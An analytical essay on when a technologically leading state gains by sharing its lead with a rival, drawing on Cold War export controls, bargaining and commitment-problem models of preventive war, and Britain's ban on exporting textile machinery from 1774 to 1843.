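# Why a leading state would or would not share its technological lead

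## What a technological lead is and what sharing it would mean

A state that leads its rivals in an important technology usually tries to stay ahead and refuses to share it. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used export controls to protect their lead. In 1987, the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* still included impeding Soviet efforts to acquire militarily useful Western technology among its three principles. President Trump reasoned the same way about China and artificial intelligence in September 2026: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (Reuters, *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI*, 2026). Yet leading states have sometimes offered to share part of their technology with rivals. In 1946, when it alone had the bomb, the United States proposed placing atomic energy under an international authority. Ronald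 Reagan offered to share missile defences with the Soviet Union, and his administration agreed to let American-built satellites fly on Chinese rockets. The puzzle is when, if ever, such an offer serves the state that makes it.

The leader is the state that is ahead in a technology, and the laggard is the state that is behind. There are at least three ways to measure the distance between them. The capability gap is how much better the leader's technology performs than the laggard's. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was at the laggard's current level. The catch-up time is how long the laggard would need to match the leader if the leader stopped advancing today.

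An example with invented numbers shows how far these measures can differ. Suppose engineers score jet engines on a single scale. The leader's engines score 100 today and scored 60 five years ago, and the laggard's score 60 now. The capability gap is 40 points and the calendar lag is five years. If the laggard gains 10 points a year, its catch-up time is four years. If it gains 4 points a year, its catch-up time is ten years, although the gap and the lag are the same. The laggard would not actually draw level by then in either case, because the leader will keep improving. If the leader continues to gain 8 points a year, a laggard gaining 10 needs twenty years to draw level, and one gaining 4 falls further behind.

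That last comparison gives the lead trend, meaning whether the leader expects its lead to widen, hold or shrink if it shares nothing. The measures can show different trends too. If both states speed up, and three years from now the leader's engines score 160 and the laggard's 100, the capability gap will have grown from 40 points to 60, while the calendar lag will have fallen from five years to three. Public claims about leads rarely make clear which measure they use. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, the 1987 panel put the Western advantage over the Soviet Union at five to ten years, which might be a calendar lag or a catch-up time.

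The Pentagon had asked for advice on the trend a decade earlier. In the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), a task force under J. Fred Bucy, an executive of Texas Instruments, proposed judging a lead by what the laggard's factories can do now and how fast they are improving. The task force thought that leads are short-lived because a leader must advance unaided, while a laggard has both its own efforts and diffusion, the spread of a technology whether or not the leader wants it. A laggard can also actively seek out the leader's technology. The Congressional Research Service (1982) described a Soviet programme to acquire Western technology that went back at least to the 1930s and had approval at the highest levels of party and government.

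The task force drew two policies from this. Where both states are improving the same technology in small steps, it expected the gap to narrow whatever the controls, so the leader should hold a technology back only until its release would add little to what the laggard already has. Where the leader has made a jump based on a new concept, few people know how the technology works and the secret is easier to keep, so the leader should release none of the key elements. This was the judgement of experienced engineers, who offered no measurements. It also makes little allowance for compounding returns, where a lead widens because it helps to produce the next advance.

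### What a leader can share and what it can take back

The leader shares its technology when it deliberately gives a rival designs, know-how, equipment, access or safety methods. This includes licensing a factory, but technology that spreads through a stolen blueprint is diffusion. Forms of sharing differ greatly in how far the leader can later undo them.

Access without transfer is the easiest form of sharing to end. The leader keeps the technology and lets the laggard use it, for instance by launching the laggard's satellite on its own rocket, and can stop at any time. But the laggard keeps what it has learned. In the 1970s American firms sold large computers to the Soviet bloc under conditions that came close to mere access. The seller kept its own staff on site and filed detailed monthly reports on how the customer used the machine. The Bucy task force put little trust in these safeguards,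 because inspectors could not be sure of detecting misuse and the seller had to report violations by its own customer. Even an honest customer would gain trained programmers and experience in running large systems, and would keep both if the computer were withdrawn.

A leader cannot recover finished products it has sold, but it can refuse to sell more or to supply spare parts. The task force found that taking a product apart rarely reveals how to make it with current methods, and concluded that the government should judge a sale by what the product itself enables the buyer to do. It made an exception for products that come with extensive instruction in operation or maintenance, since these transfer some know-how, though usually from the time the product was designed.

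Inputs such as machine tools and chips lie further along. The leader can cut off new deliveries, which hurts a laggard that uses up the input but has little effect on one that has already installed it. The task force worried most about "keystone" equipment, the one specialised machine that completes a production line of otherwise ordinary machines. It transfers no design knowledge, but it may be the only way for a country with a good industrial base to raise output fast.

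A state that shares designs, meaning drawings and technical data, cannot take them back once the laggard has copied them. Designs are often less useful than they look, because much of any technology is tacit know-how, skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. The task force called this know-how "the detail of how to do things". It ranked seventeen ways of transferring technology, and those that put teachers and learners together for a long time ranked highest. Turnkey factories, which the donor builds and hands over ready to run, came first, followed by licences with extensive teaching, joint ventures, continuing technical exchange and training. Engineering documents were in the next group. Bare patent licences, product sales without operating data, sales literature and trade exhibits were at the bottom.

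"The release of know-how is an irreversible decision," the task force wrote, and the recipient gains a base for many later advances. This is true of what people have already learned, but teaching know-how takes several years of questions and answers, so a leader that changes its mind halfway can still withhold the rest.

Separate groups for airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors arrived at nearly the same ranking, which is some reason to trust it, though the task force admitted that any such ranking was arbitrary. The ranking is also somewhat suspect because many of the task force's members worked for companies that sold high-technology products, including Boeing, General Electric and Intel, and the advice to free most product sales suited their employers.

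Safety methods are techniques for preventing accidents or unauthorised use, such as a lock that stops a crew from firing a nuclear weapon without a code. As with other know-how, the leader cannot recall them once it has shared them, but it will seldom want to, because a safer rival is less of a danger to everyone. However, a safety method may reveal how the leader's own devices work, and it may let the laggard build or deploy faster than it would otherwise have dared.

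### Relative gains

A leader that cared only about its own profit would share its technology whenever the price was high enough. The usual objection is based on relative gains, meaning what a state gains from a deal compared with what its rival gains. The Los Angeles Times article reports an estimate of the difference from US Defense Department studies. With the technology that export controls denied it, the Soviet military would have saved between $500 million and $1 billion a year, and the United States would then have had to spend an extra $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to match the Soviet advance. On these figures, a sale that earned American firms $5 billion and saved the Soviet Union $1 billion would look profitable but leave the United States much worse off, because it would have to spend another $14.6 billion to keep up. The figures may be unreliable, because both ends of the range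 give the same ratio, 14.6 to 1, which looks more like one multiplier applied to two guesses than two independent estimates. The department that produced them also advocated export controls.

Political scientists have argued over how often this worry should stop a deal. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributed the worry to the constraints states face rather than to a preference for being ahead. In his model, a state has reason to fear its rival's larger gain when the rival could profitably turn that gain into force. When the losses from fighting would be too great, the same states can cooperate without any change in their preferences. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states but matter much less among many. A leader with several competitors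 loses ground to the others when it refuses a deal with one of them. In a 1993 exchange with Powell and Snidal, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the problem.

Technology also differs from land, where relative gains look inescapable because what one state has, another lacks. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) gives the example of the border between India and China, where an agreement to respect the existing line left China with what it held and India with less than it wanted, whatever goodwill followed. A leader that gives away a design still has the design, and it loses only through what the rival can then do with it. It can lose this way without a war. In Fearon's model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), arms also influence how states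 settle their disputes, so a narrower military lead weakens the leader in every negotiation.

### A break-even rule

Set against this loss is the possibility that holding on is dangerous for both sides. Let S be the leader's expected share of the future, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the part of all disputed matters it expects to settle on its own terms. Let h be the chance of a shared disaster, one that harms both sides whoever causes it, such as an accidental nuclear war. Suppose for simplicity that the leader's share is worth nothing after such a disaster. Sharing then pays when

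S(share) × (1 − h(share)) > S(hold) × (1 − h(hold)).

The relative gains are all in S, since whatever share one state wins the other loses. The hazard h is common to both.

In an invented example, a leader that shares its lead expects to get 0.60 of the future if there is no disaster, and the chance of disaster is 5 per cent, so sharing is worth 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. If it does not share, the chance of disaster is 30 per cent, perhaps because a lagging state takes risks in its hurry to catch up. The share the leader expects to win in that case depends on how its lead is changing.

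| Lead trend if the leader shares nothing | S(hold) | 1 − h(hold) | Value of holding | Value of sharing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widens | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.665 | 0.57 | Hold |
| Holds steady | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.57 | Share, barely |
| Shrinks | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.57 | Share |

The rows differ only in the trend, which is enough to reverse the answer. Holding and sharing break even when S(hold) is 0.57 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.81. A leader with a steady lead is so close to this point that holding would win if the chance of disaster after sharing were 7 per cent instead of 5. When the lead is widening, sharing loses even if it removes the hazard entirely, because it would then be worth only 0.60, compared with 0.665 for holding. The two choices would be equal only if holding carried a 40 per cent chance of disaster. A leader whose lead is shrinking towards 0.60 anyway gives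 up nothing by sharing, so any reduction in the hazard makes sharing worthwhile.

The example assumes that a leader who shares always keeps 0.60 of the future. This is harsh on a leader with a widening lead, which might share something less valuable. If it shared only safety methods, kept 0.85 of the future and faced the same 5 per cent hazard, sharing would be worth about 0.81, easily more than holding. Getting something in return has a similar effect, because it raises S(share). The Bucy task force looked for technologies that the Soviet bloc could offer in exchange and found none in the four industries it studied, so the Soviets would have had to offer something else, such as money or restraint. The task force's own policy amounts to the rule without the shared hazard, h. It also depended on the trend in the lead, but without h a leader has no reason to give a rival anything that matters.

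The arithmetic assumes that each side keeps its promises. A laggard that grows stronger through the deal may later gain by breaking it, and if nobody can stop it, the leader may refuse an exchange that both want. This commitment problem is most severe during a power transition, when a rising state catches up with the dominant one. S(share) also depends on absorptive capacity, the laggard's ability to understand, use and improve on what it receives, because the same blueprint can be worth a great deal to one country and almost nothing to another.

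Finally, S and h describe a state as a whole, but a state does not make decisions as a single actor. The 1987 panel found that export controls were costing American jobs and revenue. Those losses fell on particular firms and workers, while the security benefits went to everyone. Firms also make their own choices. In three of its four industries, the Bucy task force saw a consistent pattern in which some companies sold Communist countries know-how that others in the same industry treated as proprietary. They sold it for cash or the promise of exclusive access to a state-controlled market.

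## Why a declining leader finds it hard to make a deal

The share of the future that a leader can expect depends on what its rival will do after catching up. Power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in his textbook *World Politics* (1958), was the first systematic account of a rival catching up. He pictured the international system as a pyramid, with one dominant state at the top, a few great powers beneath it, and the middling and small states at the bottom. The dominant state has arranged trade, borders and diplomacy to suit itself and its friends. But countries industrialise at different times, so a great power occasionally grows fast enough to catch up with it.

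Organski thought that unequal power keeps the peace, contrary to the usual view of balance-of-power writers that equality does so because neither side can count on winning. While the dominant state is far ahead, a weaker state would lose a war against it, and the dominant state already has most of what it wants. As the gap closes, the challenger gets a real chance of winning, and the danger of a major war peaks around the time it overtakes the dominant state.

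Whether the challenger goes to war when it has the chance depends on whether it is satisfied with the existing order. The United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century without a war, which power transition theorists attribute to American acceptance of the order Britain had built. Germany, which overtook Britain at about the same time, was dissatisfied with that order. The theory depends heavily on satisfaction, which is hard to measure before a war makes it clear who was dissatisfied.

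Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the idea in *The War Ledger* (1980) on the great powers since 1860, measuring power mainly by national output. Among the strongest states, they found major wars only in periods when one was overtaking another, and in only about half of those periods. They expected the aggressor to be the weaker side and to come from a small group of strong but dissatisfied countries. Organski had already written in 1968 that the twentieth century's major wars were started "almost without exception" by the weaker side, and Monteiro and Debs quote this with approval in *An Economic Theory of War* (2018).

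### The options of a state in decline

In this theory the dominant state mostly waits for the challenger to act. Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) instead describes three ways a leader can respond when its commitments have outgrown its means. It can find more resources, by taxing its people more heavily or renewing its growth through innovation. It can fight a preventive war, starting it now because it expects to be weaker later. Or it can retrench, by abandoning some commitments, sharing the burden with friendlier powers, or making concessions to the rising state.

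Sharing technology with a rival is a concession, and Gilpin worried that concessions can look like weakness and invite further demands. He thought preventive war had historically been the most attractive response to decline.

Dale Copeland went further in *The Origins of Major War* (2000). He argued that dominant military powers start major wars when they expect a steep and inevitable decline. In his view, the most dangerous leading state is strong in arms but behind in the economic resources needed to produce future arms, because it has little hope of recovering through growth. His best example is Germany before 1914, whose leaders had the strongest army in Europe but saw Russia industrialising.

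Organski and Copeland disagree about who attacks. If Organski is right, the leader should worry about helping a dissatisfied rival reach parity, but the laggard has as much reason to worry if Copeland is right, because the leader may strike while it is still ahead.

### How well the history fits

In *Destined for War* (2017), the best-known use of the historical record, Graham Allison listed sixteen cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and counted twelve that led to war. He called the danger the "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta.

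Allison's count of twelve out of sixteen is weak evidence of a pattern. Several cases are not transitions in Organski's sense. Japan's economy was a fraction the size of the American one when it attacked the United States in 1941, and the Soviet Union never overtook the United States. Some entries put several states on one side, which makes it unclear whose power the rising state was matching. Germany is the rising power in four of the sixteen, so the cases are hardly independent. The count also depends on which rivalries Allison chose to include, and those that ended quietly attract less attention from historians.

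Other objections apply to power transition theory as a whole. Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino argued in *Lost in Transition* (2009) that its supporters had rarely used case evidence to show that leaders fought for the reasons the theory gives. Xinru Ma and David Kang, in *Beyond Power Transitions* (2024), reviewed articles in leading journals and found that the Anglo-German rivalry was the most common case, while none of the articles discussed an East Asian case from before the late nineteenth century. Kim and Morrow, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), noted that big wars have usually begun as small ones. The First World War started with Austria's declaration of war on Serbia, and the Second with Germany's invasion of Poland. Other great powers then joined in, which is not how a war fought directly between a leader and its challenger would begin.

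Contrary to the usual account, Michael Beckley's *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023) argues that rising powers have become aggressive when they realised that they would *not* catch up. It gives the outbreak of the Second World War as one example. Staying ahead may therefore not keep a leader safe, because a rival that has lost hope of catching up may take more risks than one that is gaining ground.

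Organski was more careful than some of his successors. He predicted China's rise in 1958 but was cautious about predicting a war between China and the United States, as Kim and Gates point out in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China* (2015).

There is some evidence that fear of future weakness has pushed some leaders towards fighting, but the historical record does not support a broader rule that parity brings war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Fearon (1995) quotes Taylor in *Rationalist Explanations for War* but is less sweeping. Fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk war in July 1914, but he does not think it caused the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

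### A promise that nobody can enforce

Neither Organski nor Copeland quite explains why the two states do not make a deal. Because war is expensive, both would be better off agreeing in advance to whatever division of territory or influence it would produce. The rising state does not want to be attacked while it is weak, so it should be willing to make concessions for peace. Fearon argued that a commitment problem can stop two rational states from reaching such a bargain, even when each knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants.

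Suppose two states divide a good worth 1 every year, which stands for everything they dispute. Both value next year's good at d times this year's, where d is between 0 and 1, so the good in all years together is worth 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1−d). If they fight, the winner takes the whole good for ever. The leader would win a war today with probability p1, but from next year onwards with a lower probability p2. War causes the leader a one-time loss of c.

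Fighting today is therefore worth p1/(1−d) − c to the leader. If it keeps the peace instead, the rising state can offer it at most the whole of this year's good, which is worth 1. From next year the rising state will offer only as much as the leader could then get by fighting, which is p2/(1−d) − c. The leader has to discount that by d because it comes a year later. It prefers war when

p1/(1−d) − c > 1 + d[p2/(1−d) − c].

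This is Fearon's condition, restated in terms of the declining state's chance of winning instead of the rising state's. Multiplying by 1−d and rearranging gives p1 − d·p2 > (1−d) + c(1−d)².

With d = 0.9, c = 1 and p1 = 0.7, all the years together are worth 10 and war today is worth 7 − 1 = 6 to the leader. If the leader's chance of winning will fall to 0.66 next year, peace can be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 5.6 = 6.04, so the rising state can offer just enough to prevent war. If it will fall to 0.5, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and the leader fights. The rising state would have to hand over 2.4 this year to prevent that war, but only 1 is available. In this example, the leader fights if its chance will fall below about 0.656, a drop of about 4.4 percentage points in a single year.

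Both states would prefer some bargains to this war. Suppose that war would also reduce the rising state's payoff by 1, and that the two agree to give the leader 0.65 of the good every year. The leader then gets 6.5 in total instead of 6, and the rising state gets 3.5 instead of the 3 − 1 = 2 it would get from war today. But once the odds are even, war is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to the rising state, so it would rather fight than go on accepting 3.5. It will not need to fight, because war will then be worth only 4 to the leader too, and the leader will settle for 0.4 a year. Both states can work this out in advance, so the leader does not believe the promise of 0.65.

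In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. Its rival need not have bad intentions, because any rival that uses its full bargaining strength will push for terms that are worse for the declining state. Fearon gives the example of Austria and Russia before 1914. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have pushed harder there whatever its wider ambitions were. Power transition theory puts more weight on whether the rising state is satisfied. A satisfied rival may ask for less, but it would probably still ask for something once the leader could no longer refuse.

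The calculation assumes that the rising state dictates terms after the shift, which is unfavorable to the leader. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) works out the most that a rising state could credibly promise under any form of bargaining. The rising state will never accept less than it could get by fighting, but it might leave everything else to the leader. The table applies both assumptions to the example, with war again reducing each side's payoff by 1.

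| Leader's chance of winning from next year | Most that peace can be worth if the rising state sets later terms | Most that peace can be worth if the leader sets later terms | War today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 6.04 | 7.84 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 4.60 | 6.40 | 6 |
| 0.45 | 4.15 | 5.95 | 6 |

A fall in the leader's chance of winning a war to 0.5 leads to war if the rising state will set the terms of a deal, but not if the leader will. After a fall to 0.45, no form of bargaining can prevent war. Powell's general result is that bargaining must fail when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two states save by not fighting. If war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake and both states are very patient, bargaining must fail when the sudden shift exceeds 25 percentage points.

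The speed of the fall therefore matters as much as its size. If the leader's chance of winning a war falls from 0.7 to 0.5 over five years, by 0.04 a year, the rising state can offer it enough each year to prevent war, even on the terms that are worst for the leader. The same fall in a single year could lead to war.

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) provides some laboratory evidence for this mechanism. People played a two-stage bargaining game in which the rising side made an offer at each stage and the declining side either accepted it or fought. Between the stages, the rising side's chance of winning a fight increased. There were fewer preventive wars when this increase was smaller, as the theory predicts, although people playing for modest sums are very different from governments.

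Outside laboratory experiments, economic growth seldom shifts power enough to make a deal hard to reach. Monteiro and Debs call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". A new weapon, or a factory that lets a state make one, can change the odds of winning a war much faster, so technology is a more plausible source of the problem than a rival's growing output.

Powell also described a motive for preventive war that does not depend on a shift in power. A leader that can deter its rival indefinitely must also pay for deterrence indefinitely. If the two states together spend 15 per cent of their resources on arms every year, and a war would destroy 10 per cent, at least one of them would rather fight than keep paying. President Eisenhower considered this in 1953, when the Soviet Union did not yet have a large nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that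 the cost of staying ahead indefinitely might force the country to ask whether it had a duty "to initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". The United States did not start a war, but his letter illustrates how a lead can be expensive to keep even when nothing goes wrong. A simple comparison of sharing and holding the lead leaves out this cost.

### When sharing is what causes the decline

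In the models so far, the leader declines for reasons it cannot control. A leader that shares technology speeds up its own decline. It can instead keep the technology, which would hurt it much less than going to war. The commitment problem therefore leads most leaders to refuse to share rather than to fight.

With the same numbers but a steady lead, the leader's chance of winning stays at 0.7 if it shares nothing. It holds 0.6 of the good each year and the laggard holds 0.4. Now the laggard asks for a technology that would make the odds even from next year. If the leader agreed, it could hold only 0.4 a year from then on. Losing 0.2 every year from next year is equivalent to losing 1.8 today.

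The laggard would gain the same 1.8 in its share of the good. Both can come out ahead at some price only if the technology brings a further benefit, such as civilian uses or a smaller chance of a shared disaster. Suppose it would also bring the laggard civilian benefits worth 3 in total, spread over later years. The laggard would then pay up to 4.8 and the leader would accept anything above 1.8, so the two should be able to agree.

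But the laggard can give only 0.4 this year. It would have to promise at least another 1.4 later, and by then the two will be equally strong. The leader could threaten war to enforce the promise, but war would then be worth 4 to it, no more than it gets by accepting 0.4 a year. The laggard could therefore break its promise, and because the leader knows this beforehand, it does not share its technology.

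The obvious remedy is for the laggard to pay in advance with something other than the disputed good, such as money, a mine or a naval base. The laggard then bears the risk, because the leader may take the payment and withhold the technology. The other remedy is for the laggard to accept limits on what it can do later, through institutions or inspections, or by giving up some of its strength.

The two sides can also trade in stages. If a transfer lowered the leader's odds by 0.04, the leader would lose 0.36, an amount that the laggard can cover from the 0.4 it has this year. Five such exchanges would bring the leader's odds to 0.5. The leader can refuse the next transfer if the laggard has not compensated it for the last one, so neither side risks much more than one stage.

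A leader whose lead is shrinking anyway gives up less by sharing. If the laggard would reach the same level by itself in two years, a leader that shares today gives up only those two years of advantage, and an advance payment can more easily make up for the loss. The laggard, however, has no reason to pay for more than two years either. The technology's trading value falls as the lead shrinks, so a leader that expects to be caught has a reason to sell early. It may still be reluctant if the decline has already made it nervous about its rival.

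### Slices and jumps

Staged trade works when each small transfer shifts power only slightly. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) studies this for territory, which is valuable in itself and also makes its owner stronger. In its model, one state demands a new division of the land in each period, and the other either accepts or goes to war. The chance of winning depends on how much land each held in the period before. If power shifts smoothly with land, a series of concessions need not reach a point where the victim prefers to fight, although many people have drawn the opposite lesson from Munich.

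Fearon proved that the victim never fights if the land can be divided as finely as the states like, neither state enjoys gambling, and a small gain in land brings only a small gain in strength. The state making demands can always ask for an amount of land too small to be worth a war. If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, that amount is c(1−d)², where c is the victim's cost of war. With the numbers used above, this is 0.01 of the land per period, so a state that began with 0.7 of the land would lose all of it in seventy periods without fighting.

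The result removes the war but hardly reassures a leader, which can keep making concessions until it no longer exists. Whether that happens depends on how much land adds to military strength. If a small advantage in land gives a large advantage in war, the bigger state gradually absorbs the smaller one, but if extra land adds little to a state's chances of winning, concessions tend to stop at a rough balance. The first case resembles a technology with compounding returns, where a leader has much more to fear from small concessions than in a field where the laggard's gains level off.

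The leader also benefits because tacit know-how is harder to seize than land. A state can seize a strip of land and leave its rival to choose between war and acceptance, but it cannot take tacit know-how in the same way, because teaching requires a willing teacher. Fearon suspected, but did not prove, that when both sides must agree to any change, a division that neither would fight over will last. A leader that can refuse requests for training is in that position. It has less protection against theft, or against a rival that is learning quickly by itself.

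War can occur in the model again if strength jumps. Fearon's examples were a river and a mountain range, where the first strip of land on the far side gives its holder a sudden military advantage. The state asked to give up that strip may prefer to fight, although it would gladly concede the land if the other side could commit to stopping there. In Fearon's version, any jump can cause war if the states are patient and one of them is dissatisfied. Powell showed that this follows from an odd assumption that the losses from war shrink toward zero, relative to the total at stake, as the states become more patient. If war instead destroys a fixed fraction of what is at stake, small jumps don't cause it. If that fraction is a fifth, the jump again has to be about 25 percentage points.

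A leader can share much technology in stages, training engineers for one process at a time and watching what they do with it. The dangerous transfers are the ones that complete something, like the single specialised machine that finishes a production line or the last component of a first nuclear weapon. The leader cannot hand over half of such an item and wait to see whether the buyer keeps its side of the deal.

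### Bargaining over power itself

The laggard could solve the problem itself by becoming weaker. Fearon mentioned in 1995 that a rising state can have a reason to give away some of its new strength, because that makes attacking it less attractive. He saw an example in the old diplomatic practice of "compensation," in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

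*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) proves the remark formally. Its model separates the goods states want from the resources that win wars, and lets states bargain over both. An offer specifies how much of the disputed good each state gets and how much of the military resources each will hold next period. In the model, if both can be divided freely, two states never fight, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. The rising state gives up enough military resources now that it will have no reason to break the agreement later.

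Chadefaux found several cases that look like this. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul limited the rebuilt navy to two-thirds the size of the British fleet so as not to alarm Britain. After the First World War the United States was building a fleet that would have overtaken the Royal Navy, but under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 it agreed to limits and scrapped ships, some still under construction. The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 put French and German coal and steel under a common authority, so that Germany could grow richer while France could still monitor German production. Such bargains are probably more common than the record suggests, since a state that expects an arms programme to cause trouble may never start it, and then no treaty is needed. This is difficult to test, because a quiet decision not to build leaves little evidence of its motive.

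Deals over technology are hard to make because the laggard cannot hand back what it has learned. Chadefaux considered this problem for knowledge, training and experience, and did not think it made a deal impossible, because these win wars mainly in combination with material resources. A state that knows how to build missiles but has agreed to have few of them is not very dangerous. He suggested modeling power as MᵃI¹⁻ᵃ, where M is material strength, I is immaterial strength such as knowledge, and a, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to material strength.

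How far the laggard must cut its material strength to offset sharing depends on a. Suppose that sharing makes its immaterial strength four times as great. If the two kinds of strength count equally, so that a is 0.5, the laggard can return to its old level of power by cutting its material strength to a quarter. That is a large cut, but an arms treaty might achieve part of it. If a is 0.2, so that knowledge counts for much more, the laggard would have to cut its material strength to 1/256, which no state would agree to. Limits on weapons or factories can therefore reassure a leader about technologies that need a great deal of equipment, but are of little use for technologies that are mostly know-how.

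The remedy also fails when the same thing makes a state both rich and strong. In Chadefaux's example, China might be unwilling to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. A technology with valuable civilian uses has this problem, because the laggard would have to give up the uses it wants the technology for. Chadefaux showed that bargaining over such a source of power can end in war, even without a sudden jump in power, if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one does. An impatient rising state will not make large concessions now for later gains, while a patient leader thinks mostly about its later losses. He admitted that nobody can observe a government's patience directly, so the result is hard to apply.

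Third parties also make a deal harder. A laggard that limits its forces to satisfy the leader becomes weaker against its neighbours too, and the more neighbours it has, the more security it gives up. It may refuse limits that it would have accepted if the leader were its only rival. A leader asked to accept limits in return for the laggard's restraint faces the same problem.

Domestic politics can stop a deal that would suit both states. In 1930 the Japanese prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, signed the London Naval Agreement, which extended the limits of 1922. Much of the right and the army regarded this as treason, and a would-be assassin shot him the same year. Powell described how a ruling faction may refuse a settlement that would benefit the country as a whole if refusing makes the faction more likely to keep office, because its domestic opponents cannot credibly promise to make up for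 what it would lose by settling. Even if a leading state trusts its rival's present government, it has to consider who will govern in ten years, when the technology will be in use and the person who made the promise may be gone.

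## Britain's ban on exporting machines, 1774 to 1843

In the 1780s British mills spun cotton by machine on a scale no other country could match, and Parliament used criminal laws to protect that lead. The oldest, from 1696, banned the export of stocking-knitting frames. A law of 1719 punished anyone who recruited skilled workers for foreign employers. In 1774 Parliament banned the export of tools used in the cotton and linen trades, and by 1786 it had extended the ban to wool and silk machinery, to models and plans, and to equipment for the metal, paper, glass, pottery and leather trades. By then, recruiting a textile worker for a foreign country could bring a fine of £500 and a year in prison.

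Jeremy's *Damming the Flood* (1977) follows the policy from 1780 to its end through the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated the effort. It concludes that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity. Customs officers had to recognise skilled workers among a ship's passengers, and the workers could lie. Samuel Mearbeck, who reached Boston with his cutlery tools, wrote home in 1817 that American customs officers had asked whether he had taken a false oath to get out. He answered with the poet Samuel Butler's joke that an oath belongs to the man who imposes it.

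Foreign governments and investors sought out such people. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes John Holker, a Catholic and Jacobite from near Manchester, who spent several decades obtaining tools and samples for the French government and persuading English workmen to move to France. Samuel Slater went to the United States on his own initiative in 1789, taking no drawings with him. He had been apprenticed for more than six years to Jedediah Strutt, a partner of Richard Arkwright, whose water-powered frame had made factory spinning possible. In Rhode Island the merchant Moses Brown already owned American-built imitations of Arkwright's machines, but nobody could make them work properly. Slater rebuilt them with the help of local craftsmen, and by the end of 1790 they were spinning cotton at Pawtucket.

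### Free workers and licensed machines

In 1824 Parliament stopped trying to prevent skilled workers from leaving the country. The committee that recommended this met again in 1825 to consider machines, and thought that in principle the law should treat them like any other manufactured article. But many manufacturers objected, so the committee proposed that the government go on licensing exports that seemed harmless. William Huskisson, the president of the Board of Trade, saw no reason to restrict the export of machines when mechanics were free to leave, but he declined to press for repeal while manufacturers were alarmed.

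Huskisson's rule was to license the export of bulky machines that contained a lot of raw material and to refuse modern ones whose value lay in their ingenuity. James Emerson Tennent told the Commons in February 1841 that officials were said to apply this rule by allowing a machine to leave if it was driven by a screw an inch and a half thick (Hansard, *Exportation of Machinery*).

Britain prohibited the export of spinning frames but let tools leave without a licence. By 1841 these tools included lathes, drills and planing machines up to thirty feet long, which cut metal parts more accurately than a craftsman could. Tennent compared this policy to giving foreigners the tree and refusing them the fruit. Mark Philips, a member for Manchester, pointed out that such tools also saved the buyer the long apprenticeships that skilled handwork had required. Slater's generation had to carry that skill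 abroad in person, but a foreign workshop could now get some of it by buying a machine. These tools come close to what the Bucy task force later called keystone equipment.

Smugglers took out machines that could not be exported legally. Machine makers told Parliament that smuggling out everything a cotton mill needed cost 25 per cent of the price on average. The charge was 10 to 25 per cent for small machines and 40 to 50 per cent for bulky ones. One exporter shipped five hundred spiral cutters, a part used in finishing woollen cloth, as "chaff cutters". Others sent machines in pieces. If customs officers seized one piece, the owner could buy it back for almost nothing, because it was useless to anyone else. According to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post on Jeremy's article, exporters could also insure against discovery.

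The ban worked much like an export tax of about 25 per cent, with the money going to smugglers instead of the state. It also protected foreign machine makers, who could sell at home as long as they charged less than the price of a smuggled British machine. Several members of Parliament blamed the ban for the growth of machine making in Belgium, France, Switzerland and Prussia. They had an interest in saying so, and some of that industry would have grown anyway, but the change in prices was consistent with their claim. William Gladstone told the Commons in 1843 that foreign mills had once paid 50 per cent more than British mills for their machinery, and that the difference had fallen to 20 or 30 per cent since Belgium began making its own.

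### The case for repeal and the case against

Machine makers complained that they alone were barred by law from selling what they made abroad. An inventor with a foreign patent had to open a factory abroad or hand over drawings to a foreigner for a share of the profit. Official figures showed machinery exports rising from £60,028 in 1831 to £387,096 in 1840, which gave the makers some idea of what free trade might bring.

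Manufacturers who used the machines had more to lose. During the boom of 1824 and 1825, when new mills stood empty for want of machines, they feared that foreign orders would drive up the price of machinery at home. They also pointed to Scotland, which had bought its first cotton machinery from Lancashire and soon made its own. In 1841 Charles Hindley, the MP for Ashton, argued that a cotton mill might contain £60,000 of machinery and generate about the same sum in wages and profits a year. Britain would be paid for the machines only once, he reasoned, but would lose the wages and profits every year if the work went abroad with them.

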